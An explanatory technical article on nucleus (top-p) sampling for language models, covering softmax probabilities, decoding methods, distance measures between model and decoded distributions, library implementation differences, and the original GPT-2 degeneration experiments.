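# Nucleus (top-p) sampling: how it works, how it changes the variability of model outputs, and why it changes measured rates of harmful output

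## How does a language model turn probabilities into text?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, is a rule for using those probabilities to pick each next word. It keeps the most likely candidates, just enough of them to make up a chosen share p of the total probability, and picks one at random. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the rule. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), it had become the norm in chat systems by 2026, usually alongside temperature, a setting that sharpens or evens out the probabilities.

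The rule doesn't change the model, but it changes which texts come out and how often. Two teams can therefore test the same model for harmful output with different sampling settings and report different rates.

### From scores to probabilities

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, sometimes a hundred thousand or more. At each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means the token is more likely. To compute the logits, the model compresses the text so far into a single list of a few thousand numbers, then compares it with a list of the same length that it stores for each token. A better match produces a higher logit.

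A logit can be any number, negative ones included, so logits are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each result by the sum of all of them, which makes the total come to 1. For a token v with logit z(v):

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

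Hugging Face's *How to generate text* (2020), a tutorial from the company behind a popular library for running language models, uses a toy model in which only three words can follow "The". The tutorial starts from the probabilities; the logits in this table are example values that produce them.

| Next token after "The" | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 2.00 | 7.39 | 0.50 |
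| dog | 1.78 | 5.93 | 0.40 |
| car | 0.39 | 1.48 | 0.10 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave the last column unchanged. Because the exponential of a number is never zero, a real model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability at every step, even tokens that would make no sense there.

### One token at a time

The softmax covers a single step. To write a whole text, a program picks one token, appends it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until it picks a special end token or hits a length limit. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one computed from everything before it:

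P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the toy model, the most likely word after "The nice" is "woman", with probability 0.4, and the most likely word after "The dog" is "has", with probability 0.9. Given the starting word "The", "The nice woman" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and "The dog has" has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

Nobody could write down such probabilities for all texts in advance. As Aboulalaâ points out, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. But the product formula gives the probability of any one of them in a hundred steps.

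It also means that an early choice changes every distribution after it. Once the program has picked "dog", the probabilities for what follows "nice" are no longer used. The choice usually matters little, since many alternatives are near-synonyms, but sometimes it matters a great deal. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a story that begins with Billy waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship, depending on a single word.

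They also measured the effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had the model write one answer to a question. Then they went through the answer token by token, swapped in each alternative the model had given a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 new continuations from each swap. One question was about an American actress born on a certain date. Before the 34th token, the continuations most often ended in the right answer, Robin Tunney. The 34th token was "Mia", and from there on nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" produced a completely different spread of answers.

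Such forks are more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt shift in 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names, in 43% of general-knowledge exam questions, and in none of their coin-flip puzzles. These percentages are rough, because the model is old and each task had only about 30 questions. We can be more confident that forks happen at all, given how the product formula works.

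### Three basic ways to choose

The model's job ends with the probabilities. Something else has to pick the token, and there are three basic ways to do it.

**Greedy decoding** always takes the most likely token, so it gives the same text every time it runs on the same prompt, provided the computation is identical. Because it looks only one step ahead, it can miss a more probable text. In the toy model, it takes "nice" because 0.5 beats 0.4, and produces "The nice woman" at 0.20 instead of "The dog has" at 0.36. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) show formally in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that each greedy decision is only locally the best, and that the finished text is not guaranteed to be the most probable one. Greedy text also tends to repeat itself. When Hugging Face ran GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with greedy decoding from a sentence about walking a dog,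 the output repeated a whole sentence within 40 new tokens.

**Beam search** reduces this short-sightedness by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps the most probable ones. The number it keeps is called the beam width. With a width of 2, it keeps both "The nice" and "The dog" after the first step, which lets it find "The dog has" at the second. A wider beam takes more computation and still does not guarantee finding the most probable text.

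The most probable text is not necessarily the best output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, describes work on machine translation in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty text. The product formula helps explain this, because each further token multiplies the total by a number below 1, which gives short texts an advantage. Beam search has nonetheless done well where the input largely determines the output. Wiher and colleagues compared methods across five tasks and found that greedy decoding and beam search worked better for translation and summarization, while methods that draw at random worked better for story generation. Chat is closer to story generation, and Aboulalaâ reports that beam search has disappeared from conversational systems.

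**Full sampling** draws the next token at random, with each token's chance equal to the probability the model gave it. Research papers call this ancestral sampling or pure sampling. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line of length 1 that is divided into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability. In the toy model, "nice" covers the line from 0 to 0.5, "dog" from 0.5 to 0.9, and "car" the rest, so a dart that lands at 0.63 selects "dog". In software, the dart is a random number between 0 and 1.

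Full sampling favors the most likely token at each step, but over many steps the sampled text almost never matches the text from greedy decoding. Suppose the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps. The chance that full sampling picks it all ten times is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 2,900.

Full sampling also preserves the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding does not. If a model gives a continuation a probability of 45%, full sampling will produce it in about 45% of runs. Greedy decoding will produce it in every run if it is the most probable option and in none otherwise. Full sampling produces each complete text with exactly the probability that the product formula assigns to it, which makes it the right method for studying the model itself. It works less well for writing readable prose. Holtzman and colleagues show that, from the same prompt, GPT-2 produces incoherent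 text under full sampling and endless loops under beam search.

### What a random seed does

To choose each token at random, computers usually run a procedure that takes a starting number, called the seed, and produces a long series of numbers from it. The numbers look random, but the same seed always produces the same series. Sampling with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore reproduce the same text. Hugging Face fixes the seed at 42 throughout its tutorial so that readers can follow along.

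A seed fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens, but the output can still change if the sampling method changes the tokens' probabilities. In the tutorial, GPT-2 runs twice with seed 42 from the same sentence about the dog, first with full sampling and then with nucleus sampling at p = 0.92. The two texts are identical for about thirty words. Then one token is chosen differently, and the texts are unrelated after that.

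A fixed seed makes a result repeatable but not representative, because the output is still a single draw from the model's distribution. A different seed would give another, equally valid text. Measuring how often the model produces a given kind of text requires many draws.

### Entropy

How much those draws differ depends on how spread out the probabilities are. The standard measure of spread is entropy:

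H(P) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. If four tokens each have a probability of 0.25, each contributes 0.25 × 2 bits, and the entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible for four tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. Entropy is easier to picture as an effective number of choices, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. This is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. The toy model's choice after "The" has an entropy of 1.36 bits, or about 2.6 effective choices.

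Entropy varies widely within a single text. In two of Aboulalaâ's examples, nearly all of the probability is on one token after "The capital of France is", but it is spread over many tokens after "The story begins with". A rule that works well at the first position can work poorly at the second.

### What the model assigns and what comes out

The process so far involves two distributions that are easy to confuse. The model distribution, P, consists of the probabilities that the softmax yields. The decoded distribution, Q, consists of the probabilities with which tokens, and so whole texts, are generated under the decoding settings. These settings are everything that governs how tokens are chosen from P, including temperature and the threshold p.

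Welleck and colleagues describe most token-by-token methods as adapters that take P at each step and return an adjusted distribution, Q, to draw from. Full sampling makes no adjustment, so Q equals P. Greedy decoding makes the most drastic adjustment. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes it as a distribution that puts all of its probability on a single token. Most settings used in practice fall between these two. For example, a rule that barred "car" from the toy model would leave "nice" with 0.56 and "dog" with 0.44 after rescaling. Texts that begin "The car" would then have a probability of zero under Q, although they have a total probability of 0.1 under P.

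The support of a distribution is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. P's support contains every possible text, because the softmax never gives a zero, but Q's support can be far smaller. The adjustment is repeated at every token, so small differences between P and Q at each step multiply over the length of a text.

People who use or test a model see only outputs from Q. The next-token probabilities would show them P directly, but Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that the companies selling access to models increasingly withhold these probabilities and run the decoding themselves, leaving customers a few settings to adjust. Aboulalaâ writes that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings their chat products use, and that several leading models now reject any sampling settings other than the default. Even with full access to P, testers could look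 up the probability of any one text, but the probability of getting a text with some property, such as containing an insult, is a sum over far too many texts to compute.

So evaluators estimate that share by sampling many outputs. A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, decides whether each output counts as showing the behaviour in question, such as being harmful. The measured rate is the number of outputs that count divided by the total number sampled.

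The studies above used both human and machine judges. Wiher and colleagues had five people rate each text for qualities such as fluency. Bigelow and colleagues sampled 300 full responses to each question, used a second model, Google's Gemini Flash, to extract the final answer from each, and calculated the share of responses ending in each answer. Those shares describe GPT-3.5 under the settings they used, and a different Q could have produced different shares from the same model.

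## How does nucleus sampling decide which tokens may be chosen?

Nucleus sampling builds Q from P by removing the lowest-ranked tokens and redistributing their probability among the rest. The tokens it keeps at a step form the nucleus, and the ones it discards form the tail. Because P changes with every new token, the program must compute a new nucleus each time.

### The algorithm

Given the model's probabilities for the next token, the program goes through six steps:

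1. Sort the tokens from most to least likely.
2. Go down the list and add up the probabilities.
3. Stop at the first token that brings the sum to at least the threshold p. This token and all those above it are the nucleus.
4. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
5. Divide each remaining probability by the total of the nucleus, so that they sum to 1 again.
6. Draw one token at random from the result.

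Holtzman and colleagues call the nucleus the top-p vocabulary, V⁽ᵖ⁾, and define it as the smallest set of tokens that satisfies

Σ P(v) ≥ p, where the sum runs over every token v in V⁽ᵖ⁾.

They write p′ for the probability that the nucleus actually holds, which is at least p and often more. The program then draws from

Q(v) = P(v) / p′ if v is in the nucleus, and Q(v) = 0 if it is not.

Two invented distributions show how nucleus sampling works at p = 0.9. The peaked distribution has five tokens with probabilities 0.92, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The top token alone exceeds 0.9, so it is the only token in the nucleus and its probability rises to 1. The flat distribution has 25 tokens with probability 0.04 each. The first 22 tokens sum to 0.88, and the 23rd brings the sum to 0.92, so the nucleus has 23 tokens. Each one's probability rises to 0.04 / 0.92, or about 0.043. Holtzman and colleagues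 say a nucleus usually has between one and a thousand tokens.

Nucleus sampling removed a token with a probability of 0.04 from the peaked distribution but kept one in the flat distribution, because it has no fixed minimum probability. A token stays exactly when the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it sum to less than p. A token with a probability above 1 − p therefore always stays, because the tokens above it can't add up to p. At p = 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps every token with a probability above 10%, but it may well remove one at 4%, which full sampling would pick once in 25 draws on average.

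### Top-k sampling

Top-k sampling is an older rule that keeps a fixed number, k, of the most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities. It then divides each kept token's probability by the sum of the kept probabilities, so that they add up to 1. Holtzman and colleagues note that the best GPT-2 texts from early 2019 relied on top-k sampling.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes top-k and nucleus sampling as solutions to optimization problems. Top-k sampling chooses the most probable set of a fixed number of tokens, while nucleus sampling chooses the smallest set whose total probability reaches a fixed threshold.

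With k = 5, top-k sampling keeps all five tokens of the peaked distribution, including the two that are 92 times less likely than the top token. In the flat distribution, it keeps only five of 25 equally likely tokens, which together hold 20% of the probability, and renormalizing raises each from 0.04 to 0.2. No other k works well for both shapes. A k of 23 would match the nucleus in the flat case, but in a peaked distribution over a full vocabulary it would let in 22 unlikely tokens.

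Holtzman and colleagues criticize top-k sampling because the number of reasonable continuations varies with context. They argue that a small k risks bland text where many continuations are reasonable, and a large k admits unsuitable tokens where few are. Rescaling then makes those unsuitable tokens more likely than they were under P, the model's original distribution. The arithmetic is sound, but whether readers notice the difference has to be tested.

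### What the cut does at one step

Nucleus sampling multiplies the probability of every token in the nucleus by the same factor, 1/p′, so the ratio between any two kept tokens' probabilities does not change. Because p′ is at least p, the factor is at most 1/p, which is about 1.11 at p = 0.9. Top-k sampling has no such limit, and its factor was 5 in the flat distribution.

How far Q has moved from P depends on how one measures distance. A common choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences |Q(v) − P(v)| over all tokens. The tail loses a total of 1 − p′, and the nucleus gains the same amount, so half the sum is

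TV(Q, P) = 1 − p′.

This distance is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of tokens. The gap is largest for the tail, whose probability falls from 1 − p′ to zero. For nucleus sampling, the distance can't exceed 1 − p.

Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. It comes in two directions:

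KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(v) log(Q(v) / P(v))

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

KL(Q‖P) averages over draws from Q, which all come from the nucleus, where the ratio Q(v)/P(v) is always 1/p′, so the average is −log p′. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if the cut removes even one token, because it averages over draws from P, which sometimes land in the tail, where the formula divides by Q(v) = 0.

| Distribution | Rule | Tokens kept | p′ | Growth factor | TV(Q, P) | KL(Q‖P) in bits |
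|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Peaked | Top-k, k = 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flat | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 23 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Flat | Top-k, k = 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 2.32 |

The two nucleus rows have identical distances, although one nucleus has a single token and the other has 23. These measures depend only on how much probability the cut removed.

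KL(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives zero probability to some tokens that P can produce. This limits what anyone can learn about P from samples of Q. A tester who knew both distributions could correct for tokens that Q made rarer by giving them more weight, but could not do this for tokens that Q excludes, because they never appear in the samples.

Dividing by p′ is not the only way to share out the freed probability. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) defines a broader family of top-k rules that allows other ways of rescaling. But division changes P the least, in the following sense. Let R be any distribution that gives probability only to tokens in the nucleus. Then

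KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖Q) − log p′.

The last term is the same for every R, and KL(R‖Q) is zero when R equals Q and positive otherwise. So Q is the closest distribution to P that uses only tokens in the nucleus.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* derives several decoding rules from one general problem. The problem is to choose the distribution with the highest average score, minus a penalty, subject to limits on which tokens may have any probability. With the logits as scores and no penalty, the solution is greedy decoding. If the penalty is negative entropy with a weight of 1, which favours spreading probability across tokens, the solution is the softmax. Adding the requirement that all probability stay inside the nucleus gives nucleus sampling.

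### From single steps to whole texts

The probability of a whole text under Q is again a product over its steps. Each step contributes P(v)/p′, with its own p′, so for a text x of n tokens

Q(x) = P(x) / (p′₁ × p′₂ × … × p′ₙ)

if every token of x is in the nucleus at its step. If even one token is outside, Q(x) = 0.

Suppose the tokens in the nucleus have a total probability p′ of 0.92 at each of 100 steps. Only about one in 4,200 texts from full sampling would then stay inside every nucleus, because 0.92¹⁰⁰ is about 1/4,200. Nucleus sampling could never produce the other texts, and it would make each text that stays inside about 4,200 times as likely as it is under full sampling. The effect is smaller in real texts, because at many steps one token is nearly certain and p′ is close to 1.

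Q scales up some surviving texts more than others, because the divisor depends on the path a text takes. It therefore differs from the model's own distribution restricted to those texts. We can check this with the toy model from the last section, which gives "nice" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and "car" 0.1 after "The". Suppose that three words can follow "nice", with probabilities of 0.4 for "woman" and 0.3 for each of the others, and that three can follow "dog", with 0.9 for "has" and 0.05 for each of the others. We'll use p = 0.85, as Wiher and colleagues did in their comparison of methods.

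After "The", the nucleus is "nice" and "dog", and p′ is 0.9. After "nice", it takes all three words to reach 0.85, so the program cuts nothing and p′ is 1. After "dog", the word "has" reaches the threshold alone, and p′ is 0.9. Four texts survive:

| Text | P | P restricted to surviving texts | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog has | 0.36 | 0.419 | 0.444 |
| The nice woman | 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.222 |
| The nice + second word | 0.15 | 0.174 | 0.167 |
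| The nice + third word | 0.15 | 0.174 | 0.167 |

The surviving texts have a total probability of 0.86 under P, so the third column shows each text's probability under P divided by 0.86. Q instead divides the probability of "The dog has" by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the probabilities of the "nice" texts by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This makes "The dog has" twice as likely as "The nice woman" under Q, compared with 1.8 times as likely under P. The cut therefore preserves the ratios between kept tokens at a single step, but not the ratios between whole texts.

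Q and the restricted distribution differ in how they reassign the probability of the words that were cut. When the program cuts the two unlikely words after "dog", all their probability goes to "The dog has". Under the restricted distribution, all four surviving texts would share it. In general, Q gives more probability than the restricted distribution does to texts generated through steps where the program cut a lot.

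*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) calls the two kinds of divisor the local and global normalization constants. The local constant is p′, the probability left after the cut at one step, and the global constant is the total probability of all surviving texts, which is 0.86 in the toy model. A program already computes the local constant as it generates text, but it would have to sum over every possible text to compute the global one. A tester could get samples from the restricted distribution by running full sampling and discarding every text that includes a token outside the nucleus at its step, but in the 100-token example that would mean discarding about 4,200 texts for each one kept.

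The total variation distance can also be computed for whole texts. Since every divisor is at most 1, no surviving text is less likely under Q than under P. Only the texts that the cut made impossible lose probability, so the distance is their total probability under P. This is 0.14 in the toy model and above 0.999 in the 100-token example, even though the distance at each step of that example was only 0.08. Whether a measured harm rate rises or falls depends on which texts the cut removes, as a later section explains.

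### When the end token falls outside the nucleus

Nucleus sampling can exclude the special token that ends a text, like other unlikely tokens. Suppose that at every step one ordinary token has a probability of 0.95 and the end token has a probability of 0.05. Sampling from the full distribution would end the text after about 20 tokens on average, but nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 would keep only the ordinary token, so the text would never end.

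*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) proves a general version of this for recurrent models, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The proof constructs a model that always ends its texts under full sampling but places the end token outside the kept set at every step. Any decoding rule that cuts tokens can then produce an endless text. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that they are common, and a length limit stops the program in any case. Even so, a cut that removes the end token at only some steps will change how long texts are.

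### The extremes of p

At p = 1, the nucleus is the whole vocabulary, since no token has a probability of zero. Nucleus sampling then has no effect, and at temperature 1 it is the same as full sampling. When p is close enough to 0, the top token always reaches the threshold alone, so the result is greedy decoding.

A step is greedy whenever p is no larger than the probability of the top token. At p = 0.9, nucleus sampling always picks the top token if its probability is at least 90%, and otherwise samples from two or more tokens.

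The nucleus also grows in jumps as p rises. In the toy model, the nucleus after "The" is "nice" and "dog" for any p above 0.5 and up to 0.9, so raising p from 0.6 to 0.85 changes nothing at that step. Raising it from 0.89 to 0.91 adds "car". Over a long text, the distribution varies from step to step and the jumps happen at different values of p, so the overall effect is more gradual.

### What software libraries do

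Implementations of the definition differ slightly. vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to run language models, sets the logits of discarded tokens to negative infinity in its *topk_topp_sampler*. The exponential of negative infinity is zero, so running the softmax again removes the tail and rescales the nucleus in one step. Temperature has already been applied to the logits, so the cut uses the adjusted probabilities.

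The **crossing token** is the token that takes the sum across p. The original definition includes it in the nucleus, and vLLM keeps it. *TopPSampler* in Keras, a popular machine-learning library, also keeps it, but according to its documentation the sum must be greater than p, not just at least p. The two versions differ only when the sum equals p exactly. In the toy model at p = 0.9, "nice" and "dog" sum to exactly 0.9, so the original definition stops there, while the Keras version also includes "car". With real probabilities an exact match is unlikely, and rounding errors may determine whether the next token is included.

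A larger difference appears in *Source code for lmp.infer._top_p*, from the small teaching library Language Model Playground. According to its documentation, the code counts the tokens whose running total is at most p, which leaves out the token that takes the total past p. In the flat distribution, this gives 22 tokens with a total probability of 0.88. In the peaked distribution, the top token alone has a probability of 0.92, so the count is zero. Code that follows this definition needs an extra rule to keep at least one token.

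vLLM also sets a minimum number of tokens by always keeping the most likely one. Because of how vLLM makes the cut, this rule matters only when p is set to 0, where it produces greedy decoding. Keras's KerasNLP package uses a default p of 0.1, which makes decoding greedy at every step where the top token has a probability of more than 10%. Users who keep this default will see far less randomness than those who set p to 0.9.

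When tokens tie, an arbitrary choice may decide which ones are kept. The flat distribution has 25 equally likely tokens, but the nucleus needs only 23, so two of them have to be dropped arbitrarily. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* likewise lets top-k sampling break ties arbitrarily, so that it keeps exactly k tokens. vLLM's PyTorch code for top-k instead removes only tokens with lower logits than the token at rank k, so with k = 5 it would keep all 25 tokens of the flat distribution. That code runs only where a faster version for graphics processors, *topk_topp_triton*, is unavailable. For nucleus sampling, the faster version doesn't sort the tokens. It tries several cutoff values, adds up the probability above each, and narrows the range until it finds the right one. If several tokens tie at the cutoff, it keeps only as many of them as it needs to reach p, which is 23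 in the flat distribution.

Many programs let users set top-k and top-p together, and the result can depend on how the program combines them. vLLM applies top-k first, rescales the remaining probabilities, and then finds the nucleus among those tokens. Suppose k is 3, p is 0.85, and the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with the other 0.2 spread thinly over many tokens. After the top-k cut, the three probabilities become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The top two sum to 0.875, which exceeds p, so vLLM drops the third token.

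*topk_topp_sampling_from_prob*, from Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, instead describes keeping the tokens that satisfy both conditions. If both conditions refer to the original probabilities, the third token stays in, because the top three tokens together hold only 0.8, which is below the nucleus threshold of 0.85. The same settings would then give this token a probability of 0.125 in one program and zero in the other.

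On Nvidia processors, vLLM can sample tokens with a separate library, FlashInfer, which avoids sorting. According to vLLM's documentation, FlashInfer's outputs are statistically equivalent to those of vLLM's own code, but not identical. FlashInfer doesn't support separate seeds for individual requests, so vLLM uses its own code when a request includes a seed. Adding a seed can therefore change which code picks the tokens, though the distribution should stay the same.

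vLLM can also report the log-probabilities of tokens, and by default it reports the raw values from before the cut. These describe P. A tester who wants the probabilities that governed the draw, Q, has to select a different mode or work them out from the formula above.

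## Why does removing unlikely tokens improve text?

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling in 2019 to fix two problems in long generated texts. Greedy decoding and beam search produced repetitive loops, while sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense. They called both problems degeneration. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 and is now dated, but their explanation can be tested on newer models.

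"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" includes an example in which GPT-2 continues a prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With sampling from the full distribution, it produced a garbled interview about creatures called Bolivian Cavalleros.

### Why the most probable text repeats itself

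Holtzman and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-2 assigns to a phrase after it has already appeared several times. The probability rose with every repetition for nearly all the phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones. Once greedy decoding starts repeating a phrase in this way, it cannot stop, because each repetition makes the next more probable.

Searching harder for probable text leads further away from human text, because GPT-2 gives human writing a much lower probability per token than it gives the output of beam search. People seldom use the most predictable word many times in a row. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. That explanation is a conjecture, but the gap in probability has been measured.

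### The unreliable tail

Sampling from a perfect model's full distribution would produce text with the same statistics as human writing. GPT-2's samples fell short of this, which Holtzman and colleagues blamed on the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together have too much probability.

Suppose that 50,000 unsuitable tokens share 1% of the probability at every step. Each has, on average, a one in five million chance of being picked, but sampling from the full distribution picks one of them about once every hundred tokens. The chance that a 200-token passage contains none of them is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so about 87% of such passages contain at least one. Reducing that figure to 10% would require lowering the unsuitable tokens' combined probability to about 0.05% at each step.

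A single bad token can make the text after it worse, because every later distribution depends on it. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that training brings a model's predictions close to human usage when humans wrote the context. The predictions can be quite different from what a person would write next when the context comes from the model itself.

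*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) uses a 5-gram model to show how one unlikely word can make the rest of a text incoherent. The model predicts each word from the previous four by counting which words followed them in its training text, and its output is coherent over short stretches. When every word in the vocabulary was given a little extra probability, the model eventually produced a word that had never followed the previous four. It had no counts for the new sequence, so it chose the next word using only the extra probability, and the text turned into a string of random words. A neural network can draw on similar contexts it has seen, so its text would probably become incoherent less abruptly.

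Nucleus sampling prevents such draws, but it also removes suitable tokens, so whether the exchange is worthwhile has to be measured.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They gave it openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 passages with each method. Each passage ended when the model produced an end token or the passage reached 200 tokens. They compared the passages with human text on several measures.

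**Perplexity** measures how improbable a text is under a model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/n) Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)), where the sum runs over all n tokens.

A perplexity of 12 is equivalent to choosing each token from 12 equally likely ones. Researchers usually want a model to give human text a low perplexity, but here GPT-2 was used to measure the perplexity of its own output, and the aim was to match that of human text.

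**Self-BLEU** measures how similar the generated passages are to one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score from 0 to 1 that reflects how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other generated passages as the references, so a lower score means more variety. Holtzman and colleagues scored 1,000 of the 5,000 passages from each method, comparing each one with the other 4,999.

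**Repetition** is the share of passages that end in a loop, meaning a phrase of at least two tokens that occurs three or more times in a row.

**HUSE** (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) measures quality and variety in a single score. A classifier labels passages as human or generated based on the probability the model gives each passage and how typical it seems to human raters. A higher score means the classifier makes more errors. For each method, 20 people rated each of 200 passages.

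| Method | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% | – |
| Full sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9, no cut | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
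| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nearly three-quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop. Full sampling avoided loops and produced slightly more variety than human writers did, but its perplexity was almost twice that of human text. A perfect model would show no such gap, so the gap is evidence that GPT-2's probabilities were wrong somewhere, though not that the tail was the only problem. Nucleus sampling came close to human text on every measure. Its repetition rate was 0.36%, compared with 0.28% for human text, a difference of 4 passages in 5,000.

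The results support removing unlikely tokens more strongly than they support using nucleus sampling to do it. Raising p raises the perplexity, so some value of p was bound to match human text on that measure. Top-k sampling with k = 640 was also close to human text on every measure and matched its repetition rate exactly. Holtzman and colleagues object that the probability of the generated text varies widely with such a large k, which they take as a sign of incoherence. They have a clearer case against the smaller values of k that people normally used, because k = 40 gave a perplexity of only 6.88, well below that of human text.

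The HUSE scores need a larger caveat because Holtzman and colleagues generated the passages from a mixture, with a weight of 10% on GPT-2's original distribution and the rest on the truncated one. When they first applied the measure without the mixture, top-k and nucleus sampling scored close to zero, even though human raters preferred their output. Human writing often includes a token that the cut excludes, which gives the whole passage a probability of zero and makes it easy for the classifier to recognize.

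The score of 0.97 is therefore for a softened version of nucleus sampling. If the tail holds the full 5% of the probability that p = 0.95 allows, the mixture draws from it at 0.5% of steps. Over 200 tokens, that gives a 63% chance of at least one tail token. The score shows that making tail tokens ten times rarer helped GPT-2, but it doesn't show that removing them entirely produces text that is hard to tell from human writing.

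Pillutla and colleagues' MAUVE score handles zero probabilities better. It compares a model's output with human text and penalizes both unrealistic output and kinds of human text the model fails to produce. To do this, it measures how far each distribution is from a blend of the two, which stays finite even where one distribution is zero.

Hewitt and colleagues report MAUVE scores, where higher is better, for four sizes of GPT-2. Full sampling scored 0.589 on the smallest model and 0.882 on the largest, while nucleus sampling scored 0.874 and 0.944. Nucleus sampling also scored higher on the two middle sizes. The comparison somewhat favors nucleus sampling, because they chose the value of p that gave the best score, and full sampling has no setting to tune. The gap was much smaller on the largest model than on the smallest, so the benefit might shrink further as models improve.

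### Truncation as the reverse of smoothing

Holtzman and colleagues showed that cutting the tail helped but left open why a well-trained model would have a bad tail. Hewitt and colleagues trace it to the way models learn. During training, the penalty for each token of human text is −log P(token), which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model can avoid very large penalties by keeping a little probability on every token. Setting aside 1% of the probability for unexpected tokens adds about 0.015 bits to the penalty on an ordinary token, while a token with a probability of one in a billion incurs a penalty of about 30 bits when it appears.

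Older language models, such as the 5-gram model above, needed this insurance added by hand, a step called smoothing. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that neural models learn to smooth on their own, and they write the model distribution as a mixture:

P(v) = λ P\*(v) + (1 − λ) U(v)

P\* is the true distribution, U is a nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and λ is a number close to 1 that can change from step to step. Smoothing makes sense for scoring existing text, where a single token with zero probability would give the whole text zero probability, but it makes less sense for generating text, because every draw from U is a more or less random token. On this account, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing by keeping only tokens to which P\* gives some probability.

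This account also suggests a probability threshold for removing tokens. If U is exactly uniform, λ is at least 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, smoothing can add at most 0.2/50,000, or four in a million, to a token's probability. Any token above that threshold must have some probability under P\*, so there is no reason to remove it. But nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 can remove tokens with a probability of almost 5%. For example, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald", so the nucleus contains only "Trump" and the names of all other Donalds are removed.

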